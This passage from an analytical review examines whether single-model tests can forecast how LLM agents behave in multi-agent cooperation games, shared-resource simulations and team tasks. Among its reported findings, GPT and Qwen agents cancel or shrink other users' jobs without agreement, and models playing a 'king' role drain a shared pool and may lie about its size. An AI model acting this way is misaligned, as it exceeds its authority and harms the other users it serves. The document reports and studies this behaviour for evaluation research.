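Huynh and colleagues tested each model with five scripted partners who always contributed 0, 2 or 4, or copied the group's recent average. When the partners always contribute 0 or always contribute 4, the model cannot change the outcome, so it earns the most by contributing nothing. The model contributed something in all 500 of these games.

That alone doesn't show blind habit, because a player who doesn't yet know its partners may sensibly pay for a few rounds. Payments made after the outcome is certain are harder to justify. With partners who always pay 4, the pool reaches 120 by the end of round six at the latest. With partners who always pay 0, the pool can no longer reach 120 after round six, even if all six players pay the maximum from then on. If the model has paid 4 every time, this happens after round seven instead. The table shows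 each model's total payments and how much of that total it paid after the outcome was certain.

| Model | Total beside partners paying 0 | After failure was certain | Total beside partners paying 4 | After success was certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 7.8 | 0.1 | 15.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 13.9 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen | 29.9 | 12.1 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Grok | 30.7 | 11.1 | 32.9 | 16.2 |

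Claude, Gemini and Luna almost completely stop paying once their money can no longer make a difference. Qwen and Grok keep paying, and neither fear of losing their savings nor concern for the group can explain why. Arithmetic mistakes might, since the prompt lists past payments but not the running total. But the other three models received the same information and rarely made this mistake.

Qwen does respond to its partners, but at its own expense. It pays much more than usual when they pay nothing, as if trying to make up a shortfall that is too large for it. Whether partners always paid 0, 2 or 4 explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in what Claude, Gemini, Luna and Qwen paid. Risk and its interaction with the type of partner explained at most 5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a player who always made the most profitable choice. These models therefore adjust far more to the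 people or programs around them than to the risk, which is consistent with their failure to act on their own correct answers about payoffs.

The scripted test also predicted how the four models other than Grok would rank by payment beside five copies of Grok, which self-play could not. In self-play, Qwen pays the least of the four. Beside either scripted partners who always pay 4 or copies of Grok, it pays the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and Luna. A random ordering of four models would match one time in 24, so this is encouraging but not conclusive. The amounts matched less well, partly because Grok does not always pay 4. A scripted game also requires only ten decisions from the model under test, instead of sixty from a full group.

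Tests with scripted partners can still mispredict how a model plays with real models. Qwen reached the target in 3 of 50 games with partners who always paid 2, but in 11 of 30 with five copies of Gemini, which plays almost exactly like that script. Seat position may be part of the reason. The scripted experiment always put the model in seat 1, while the mixed groups also used other seats. In 30 self-play games, the copy of Qwen in seat 1 paid exactly 18 units every time, while the average over all six seats was 18.4. An evaluator should therefore move the tested model between seats.

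### Why copies can fail by making the same sensible choice

Qwen and Luna both skip payments in the last round, but under different conditions, so they need different forecasts. Over all the games with the original prompt, Qwen paid nothing in 93 per cent of last-round decisions where the others' fair shares would suffice, and equally often where the group needed its payment, so its choice depends on the round number. Luna paid nothing in 53 per cent of last-round decisions where the others' fair shares would suffice, but in only 2 per cent of those where the group needed its 2 units.

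Luna's rule makes sense for one player but works badly when six copies all follow it. If the pool stands at 110 before the last round, any five payments of 2 will complete it, so each copy can reason that the others will pay. If each independently skips half the time, at least five pay in only 7 of 64 cases. Luna's groups reached the target in 92 per cent of games when the pool was exactly on schedule at 108, but in only 27 per cent when it was slightly ahead, at 110 to 118. A test of one copy with five reliable partners would have missed this problem, because the partners would have completed the pool and the copy's skipped payment would have looked like a sensible saving.

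Qwen's habit of paying nothing in the last round did more damage overall. Of the 385 mixed groups that missed the target, 323 included Qwen. Replacing each of its last-round zeros with a payment of 2, with every other move unchanged, would bring 298 of those 323 groups to the target. This calculation shows what was missing from the pool, but it doesn't predict the effect of correcting the habit, because the other models might then play differently.

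### Changing the size of the group

The same model can also produce different results in groups of different sizes. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, using groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players. To make such large groups practical, they had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program, which played the game. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group, using words such as "altruistic", and half asked for one that served the player. They collected 512 programs for each combination of model, game and attitude.

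In a common-pool game with groups of four, programs written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite earned a large share of the best possible total, whatever the mix of attitudes. In groups of 64, even groups made up entirely of its group-minded programs got only halfway from the worst possible total to the best. Group-minded programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well at every group size. An evaluator who tested only groups of four would therefore have rated Gemini's programs the safest of the three, even though they did worst in large groups.

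Cooperation can break down more easily in a larger group even if the players' rules stay the same. Suppose that everyone cooperates until somebody defects, and that each player has a 5 per cent chance of defecting by accident in a given round. Four players will all avoid defecting in that round 81 per cent of the time, but 64 players will do so only 4 per cent of the time. This probably doesn't explain Gemini's decline, because Willis and colleagues found that most common-pool programs reacted to the remaining stock rather than the other players' moves.

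Group size can also change the incentives. In the public goods game, the group doubles each contribution and shares it equally, so a contributor gets back half of each unit they contribute in a group of four, but only about 0.03 of it in a group of 64. Anyone using a questionnaire that measures a fixed concern for others would have to account for this difference before forecasting play in either group.

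Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tend to copy the model and attitude of others who earn more. The table shows the average results once they had settled after many rounds of copying. Group earnings are scaled so that 0 per cent is the lowest possible total and 100 per cent is the highest.

| Game | Group earnings, groups of 4 (%) | Group earnings, groups of 64 (%) | Users with a group-minded prompt, groups of 4 (%) | Same, groups of 64 (%) |
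|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65 | 4 | 40 | 11 |
| Collective risk | 57 | 23 | 18 | 9 |
| Common pool | 91 | 15 | 56 | 19 |

Cooperation is better protected in small groups because chance sometimes puts only cooperative players together. If half of all users are group-minded, about 1 in 16 groups of four will contain only group-minded users, and the high earnings of those groups attract imitators. A group of 64 will almost never contain only group-minded users. A live model might revise its strategy during a game, but the programs cannot, so these figures are better evidence that larger groups pose a risk than of how large that risk is.

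Huynh and colleagues found that the number of users matters even when every game has six players. In their simulation of imitation at a risk of 0.9, a population of six users most often ended up using Qwen, because whoever contributes less than the others in the same game earns more. The resulting groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if users had picked a model at random. In a population of 30, which mixes into new groups of six, almost everyone ended up using Gemini and the groups always reached the target. The switch from Qwen to Gemini happened with as few as seven users.

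Group size can reverse a model's preference. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), pairs of agents repeatedly choose between two words and score points when they pick the same one. This is a coordination game, with no conflict between the individual and the group. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For the pair "her" and "his", four models had nearly identical individual preferences, but in groups, two of the models settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

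Larger groups were also more predictable. In one example with GPT-4o, the share of groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 63 per cent to 100 per cent as group size increased. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

A single agent's first choice would have predicted these results poorly. Flint and colleagues instead measured how likely an individual agent was to choose each word after every possible history it could remember, then used these probabilities to simulate groups. The simulations closely matched groups of live models. An evaluator can test every history in a game with two words and a short memory. A ten-round game with three possible payments and six players has far too many histories, so the evaluator would have to choose which ones to test.

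### One agent per user or one agent for everyone

A company can also change a group's results by reorganising the work. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They tested the same models in both arrangements, using 77 scenarios with a shared resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget.

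In the computing task, between 4 and 16 researchers each want a list of jobs done overnight, and the budget cannot cover them all. A single Claude Opus 5 agent completed work worth 64 per cent of the best possible value. Teams of Opus 5 agents reached 30 per cent when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they could not. The corresponding figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 32, 12 and 2 per cent.

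Greed does not explain well why the Opus teams failed. Their agents never cancelled or shrank another user's job without agreement, while GPT and Qwen agents often did so 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An individual test that rewarded consideration for others could therefore have favoured behaviour that went with lower group scores, although the interference may be unacceptable for other reasons.

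The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action on the jobs fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause. Adding an agent to direct the others improved the Claude teams' results at every size.

The clinic scenarios test whether a model's results as a single agent at least predict its rank in a team. An urgent patient needs an appointment on a full calendar, so the agent must rebook someone else to make room. The table gives success rates in scenarios where the relevant facts arrived over several calls.

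| Model | One agent for everyone (%) | One agent per caller (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 76.3 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6 | 44.8 |

The rank correlation is 0.7, but with five models its approximate 95 per cent interval runs from −0.48 to 0.98. The best single agent lost 36 percentage points in teams and came third, while Qwen3.8 Max lost 8.

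Part of the difference arises because the single agent sees every call, while team members have to pass facts to one another. When callers gave all the facts at once, GPT-5.6 Sol's team scored 92.8 per cent, close to its single agent's 96.8, but Opus 5's team still trailed its single agent by 12 points. Clearer instructions raised the Opus team's success over all the clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3. The instructions were to book urgent patients the same day, act on facts from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call.

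No individual score can predict such differences on its own, because a model has the same score in both arrangements. Opus 5 reached 64 per cent of the best value in one arrangement of the computing task and 30 per cent in the other. A forecast based only on its score must give the same number for both, so its errors average at least 17 points. The forecast also needs to include the arrangement, because measuring the score more precisely would not lower that minimum.

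### When the average choice stays the same

A group's result can change even if its members choose each option as often as before. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, agents send jobs to two servers, one of which has just recovered from a failure. At the final decision, nine agents have one unfinished job each. The recovered server can process six jobs and the other can process two, so the group can finish eight by using both. In 24 groups of nine Claude Haiku 5.5 copies, the agents had a description of how recovery worked and saw a record that the recovered server was working again. Every copy chose that server, so each group finished six jobs and left the other server idle.

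The agents could have avoided this without being more generous. If eight others are at the recovered server, an agent that joins them has a six in nine chance of finishing its job, while one that goes to the idle server is certain to finish. The agents needed to make different choices, but they had identical prompts.

Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. Each number appeared equally often in both conditions. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups with different numbers finished more jobs, although the overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed.

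A simplified example shows how this is possible. Suppose that an agent chooses the larger server for seven of the nine numbers and the smaller server for the other two. If every member has the same number, they all go to the same server. They finish six jobs in seven cases out of nine and two jobs in the other two, an average of 5.1. If each of the nine members has a different number, seven go to the larger server and two to the smaller, and they always finish eight jobs. In both conditions, agents choose the larger server 78 per cent of the time.

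An evaluator who recorded only that percentage would forecast the same result for both groups. Testing one agent repeatedly with different numbers would show that its choice depends on the number, but to forecast the group's result, the evaluator would still need to know whether the group's members will see the same number in deployment.

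## Forecasting shared-resource simulations and teamwork

Agents can overfish because they miscalculate, not only because they are greedy, so an evaluator could test how well a single model understands the resource instead of how generous it is. Piatti and colleagues tried this in 2024 with GovSim, and the test scores correlated strongly with how long groups sustained the resource. Kumar and colleagues later tried to use behaviour in economic games to forecast a more practical kind of teamwork, writing scientific reports.

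### GovSim's tests of a single model

Besides the fishing lake, GovSim has a pasture that sheep graze and a river that factories pollute. All three follow the lake's doubling rule, so each of five agents can sustainably take a tenth of the current stock. If the lake holds 60 tons and they take 6 tons each, they leave 30, which doubles to 60. If they take 10 each, which would be safe in a full lake, they leave 10 and start the next month with 20. Agents who stick to a fixed catch can therefore empty a lake that is no longer full.

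The original experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, and most of their groups collapsed within the first two months. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53 per cent of runs.

Piatti and colleagues also gave each model four kinds of problem to solve alone, with 150 of each. Three kinds require a calculation. In the fourth, the model states how much it would take this month, and any answer from zero up to the sustainable share counts as correct. The table shows how strongly the score on each kind correlated with survival time. The first column of figures uses the paper's results averaged across all three scenarios. The other columns use the separate scores in its appendix and leave out GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, because the fishery scores list both under the same name.

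| What the model has to give | All scenarios averaged | Fishery | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next month's stock, if each agent takes a stated amount | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| The amount it would take itself | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| The largest sustainable share, if all take the same | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| The largest sustainable share, with no hint about the others | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

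Averaged across scenarios, the correlations are about three times the typical figure for SVO in people, but they vary widely from one scenario to another. The question about the model's own catch was the best predictor overall but almost useless for the river. Calculating next month's stock predicted survival well for the river but not at all for the pasture. With 14 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, and no test does so in all three scenarios.

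Most of these figures also depend mainly on a few models. In the river scenario, for 11 of the 14 models, the group collapsed in the first month of every run, so the correlations depend mainly on the other three models' scores. The comparison doesn't adjust for general capability either.

### Understanding or restraint

The three calculations have right answers, so they measure understanding. Only the question about the model's own catch could reveal a social preference, and the answer is hard to interpret. A model may take too much because it can't calculate the limit, because it predicts that the others will take very little, or because it favors itself over them. Restraint may not reflect concern for the others, since even a purely selfish agent earns more over twelve months if the lake survives.

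Llama 3 70B could calculate a sustainable share but rarely chose one. When told that all agents take the same amount, it found the largest sustainable share in 97 to 100 per cent of problems, depending on the scenario. When choosing for itself, it took a sustainable amount in only 4 per cent of the fishery problems, 3 per cent of the river problems and none of the pasture problems. With 60 tons in the lake, picking a whole number at random would give a sustainable amount 11 per cent of the time (7 of 61 options). Llama did worse than that, so it was consistently taking too much. Its groups collapsed in the first month in all three scenarios.

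Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory that stated the sustainable limit and warned that the stock would shrink if everyone exceeded it. With this addition, Llama 3 70B's groups survived all twelve months in every fishery and river run, but still lasted only one month in the pasture. The model could already calculate the limit, so the sentence probably got it to use the number. Claude 3 Haiku's fishery groups survived twelve months instead of one. That model had found the limit in only 9 per cent of the fishery problems, so the sentence may also have supplied knowledge it lacked.

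An evaluator could measure restraint more directly by telling the model the sustainable share and the amount each of the other agents will take, then asking how much it will catch. If the model still takes too much, neither an arithmetic error nor a wrong guess about the others can explain it.

The story around a game can affect how models play it, and even a perfect test of the arithmetic would miss this effect. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* describes a version of GovSim in which the agents share a house that fills with rubbish, and removing it takes time and resources. This version is mathematically equivalent to the fishery. Of the 11 models that played both versions, three survived all twelve months in every fishery run, and eight did so in every rubbish run. The housemates often discussed taking turns, which the fishers never did, so the models may have been drawing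 on familiar customs about chores.

### Newer models and unequal power

Newer models often pass the basic sustainability test, which makes it less useful for ranking them. DeepSeek V3's groups survived every fishery run in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and caught more than 99 per cent of the sustainable maximum. GPT-4 Turbo's groups did equally well. The results differed when four copies of either model shared the lake with one GPT-4o Mini, which overfished in the first month. DeepSeek's groups still survived every run, while GPT-4 Turbo's lasted 3.7 months on average.

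The stock rule suggests how a group of good fishers can fail like this. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each in the first month and the fifth takes 20. They leave 40 tons, which double to 80, so the sustainable share is now 8. If all five still agree to take 10 tons each, the lake holds 60 tons at the start of the third month and 20 at the start of the fourth, and it runs out during that month. A test that used only a full lake would not show whether a model adjusts its catch after such a loss.

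In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) ran similar tests on six models, including GPT-5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds, and whatever they left each round doubled, up to $120. When all four copies had equal powers, five of the six models survived every run, and the sixth, o4-mini, survived two of five.

Survival time in these equal groups correlated at 0.74 with how often a model chose a sustainable amount when tested alone. With six models, this correlation isn't statistically significant, and it depends entirely on o4-mini. o4-mini answered 82 per cent of its 50 questions correctly and the others at least 86 per cent, a gap of as few as two answers.

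The test scores were much less informative when one copy had more power. A "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "king" also chose last and could take everything left. The table shows how many rounds the pool lasted on average.

| Model | Equal powers | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
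| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

GPT-4o Mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 of its test questions, yet as king it typically emptied the pool in the first round. Sensible self-interest cannot explain this. In each round, a player earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. If the other three take $15 each, a king who also takes $15 earns 5 + 15 = 20, and can do so again in the next round. A king who takes all the remaining $75 earns 25 once and ends the game. A king who took $15 every round would earn about 240 over twelve rounds.

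All six models scored between 92 and 96 per cent on questions that compared taking the maximum at once with a sustainable strategy. Like the players in Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game, they could identify the plan that earned more but didn't follow it.

A pool's survival doesn't prove goodwill, either. In the king games Borah shows lasting all twelve rounds, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little at first and a large share in the final round, as a patient selfish player would. People who read samples of GPT-4o's reasoning judged 88 per cent of them prosocial when it was a subordinate, but only 50 per cent when it was a king who could also lie about the size of the pool. Each role had only about ten samples, but the drop suggests that a model's orientation may not be fixed.

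A group's rules also affect whether it survives. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents in a GovSim fishery write their own rules and can penalise large catches or expel a member. When fish were abundant, this raised the share of groups that survived with all five members by 22.5 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared when the lake could not support all five.

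Survival time is also a poor measure of how well a group used its resource. GPT-4o's groups survived every fishery run in the original experiment but caught only 59 per cent of the sustainable maximum. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) instead compares groups' results with what a planner acting for everyone could sustain, which is a better target for forecasting how much a group will earn.

### From economic games to scientific reports

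Kumar and colleagues tried to forecast teamwork from play in economic games. They tested 41 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, in six games and then in teams that wrote scientific reports.

Ten copies of a model usually played in two groups of five, and each game ran 50 times. Three of the six games are versions of ones described earlier: the common-pool game without regrowth, the same game with the option to fine other players, and a collective-risk game with ten players. In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort among all ten players, minus its own effort. In the public goods game, players divide 10 tokens between themselves, their own group's pool and a pool for everyone. The sixth is a team-production game.

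To produce the reports, four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence on data, modelling, evaluation and writing. They analysed artificial datasets with known answers, on subjects such as animal populations and faulty sensors. The teams paid for their tokens from a shared budget of $0.50 to $10. The experiment covered 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions in 17,388 runs. GPT-5.4 Mini scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

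The table gives the main regression results. Each figure is the change in a report's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the game behaviour, holding the other games and several measures of capability constant.

| Game behaviour | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal in the team-production game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
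| Contribution to own group in the public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Effort in the weakest-link game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contribution in the collective-risk game | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Amount taken in the common-pool game | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (uncertain) |
| Amount taken in the common-pool game with fines | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative profiles "robustly predict" how well the teams perform, and that this does not just reflect general ability. They have some good evidence. The regression adjusts for model size, whether the model reasons before answering, and benchmark scores in following instructions, general knowledge and mathematics. It also allows for random error in the game scores. Rewording the game prompts made almost no difference to average play, and a second judge from another company largely agreed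 with the first on quality and completeness, though less on accuracy.

However, the study doesn't show that a solo test can forecast teamwork, because all six predictors come from group play among copies of one model. It is closer to Abels and colleagues' forecasts of one game from another, though its two tasks differ much more.

### What the coefficients mean

Heavy withdrawal in the team-production game is the only behaviour that goes with worse reports on all three measures. Kumar and colleagues contrast investing in team production with greedy strategies, but in this game, withdrawing is how a player invests. Each player withdraws 0 to 10 units from a shared pool of 200 to do its work, and pays one point per unit. If the players on a team withdraw *w*₁ to *w*₅ units, the team produces

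1,000 × (share of the pool left) × (*w*₁/10) × (*w*₂/10) × (*w*₃/10) × (*w*₄/10) × (*w*₅/10)

If both teams produce at least 50, every player receives 20 points. When all ten players withdraw 5 units, each team produces only 23 and everyone loses 5 points. At 6 units each, each team produces 54 and everyone earns 14 points. At 10 units each, each team produces 500, but everyone earns only 10 points because they withdrew more than necessary. A player who withdraws nothing makes its team fail.

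The best withdrawal is therefore in the middle, but the regression fits a straight line. It treats a drop from 9 to 6 units, which saves money, and a drop from 6 to 3, which makes the project fail, as equally good signs.

High withdrawal may simply be a sign that a model doesn't understand the games. Several of the smallest models chose numbers close to 10 wherever they could. They took 9.5 to 10 units from the common pool, chose effort levels of 9.9 to 10 in the weakest-link game, and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 units a round to a collective-risk pool that needed only 1.25 from each player. If these models also withdraw close to 10 units in the team-production game, the score partly measures a habit of choosing high numbers. The capability measures in the regression may remove some of this effect, but probably not all of it.

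The other five games don't show that more cooperative models write better reports. If contributing more, making more effort and taking less all count as cooperation, six of the 15 coefficients for these games link cooperation with better reports, eight link it with worse ones, and one is too uncertain to classify. For example, models that gave more to their own group in the public goods game wrote reports that scored higher for quality but lower for accuracy and completeness.

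The two common-pool games are especially hard to interpret because they are almost the same game but have large coefficients of opposite signs for quality. This often happens when two predictors overlap heavily. If a model takes one standard deviation more in both games, its predicted quality rises by 0.13 and its predicted completeness by 0.35, while its predicted accuracy falls by 0.05. These combined results give little support to the idea that restraint makes a good team member.

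Kumar and colleagues also tested prompts that ask a model to consider what others are thinking. The prompts moved play in the games slightly closer to the best outcome for the group. In the report task, the prompts improved completeness by 0.02 and had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. Because the change in the games was small, this is only weak evidence that making a model more cooperative in games would not improve its reports.

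### How scarce the budget was

The teams may rarely have faced a real conflict over their shared budget. The median model used about 131,000 input tokens and 30,000 output tokens per run. At the experiment's prices of $0.0005 and $0.003 per thousand tokens, that costs about 15 cents, less than a third of the smallest budget. Only two of the 41 models averaged more than 50 cents per run. Larger budgets also made no detectable difference to accuracy, quality or completeness.

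Report scores measure cooperation only indirectly, because one agent's coding mistake can lead to a poor report, and a team whose members hardly interact can still write a good one. To test a forecast of cooperation, researchers would need a budget that regularly runs short and a record of how much each team leaves for later teams.

### Why 3,473 conditions may count as 41 models

Each model appears in the regression about 85 times on average, always with the same game scores. The published equation adds up the effects of the games, the working conditions and the model's capabilities, but has no separate term for each model and treats everything else as independent random error. If a model writes good reports for a reason the predictors don't measure, such as skill with the coding tools, the regression counts each of its conditions as new evidence that its game behaviour predicts good reports.

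A standard correction shows how much this could matter. If a share *ρ* of the unexplained variation is common to all of a model's conditions, the intervals around the game coefficients should be wider by a factor of roughly

√(1 + (85 − 1) × *ρ*)

If *ρ* is 0.1, the intervals become about three times as wide, and the links between accuracy and two measures, weakest-link effort and public goods contributions, are no longer distinguishable from zero. If *ρ* is 0.3, the intervals become five times as wide, and the links between withdrawal and accuracy and between public goods contributions and completeness are also no longer distinguishable from zero. Withdrawal's links with quality and completeness remain distinguishable from zero at both values of *ρ*, so they are probably the most reliable results in the study, though it is unclear what withdrawal measures.

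This correction is still fairly generous because it assumes that every model has the same number of conditions, when the number ranges from 6 to 179. The two largest Gemma 4 models and both Qwen3.6 models, which are among the most capable in the study, together contribute only 43 conditions. The regression also estimates the separate effects of six game scores and five capability measures from 41 models, although detecting even one typical correlation takes about 85 models.

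Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the game scores vary only between models, and add the capability measures in response. In the appendix, they address a separate concern, that the report scores might have influenced the estimates of game behaviour. They estimated the game behaviour first and fitted the report scores separately. Most signs stayed the same, but the coefficient linking quality to the amount taken in the common-pool game with fines halved, from −0.52 to −0.26. The second stage still used all 3,473 conditions without a term for each model, although the paper's other regression, which explains behaviour in the games, does include one.

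So far, "robustly predict" describes only how well the equation fits models that have already written their reports. To show that it can forecast, someone would need to test it on models left out of the fitting and compare its predictions with those from the capability measures alone.

### What the games save

Playing all six games once took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single team run. The games were therefore about seven times faster, far less than the median speedup of 67 times that the paper's introduction reports. A stable profile also needs about 20 repetitions, which take half an hour, about as long as three team runs.

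An evaluator can reuse a game profile for many tasks, whereas three team runs may be a poor guide to a different kind of work. But the team runs measure the result that the evaluator cares about, and they include the tools, roles and instructions that the agents will have in deployment. Kumar and colleagues could compare the two methods with data they already have, by testing whether three team runs for each model or its game scores better predict its performance in the remaining runs.
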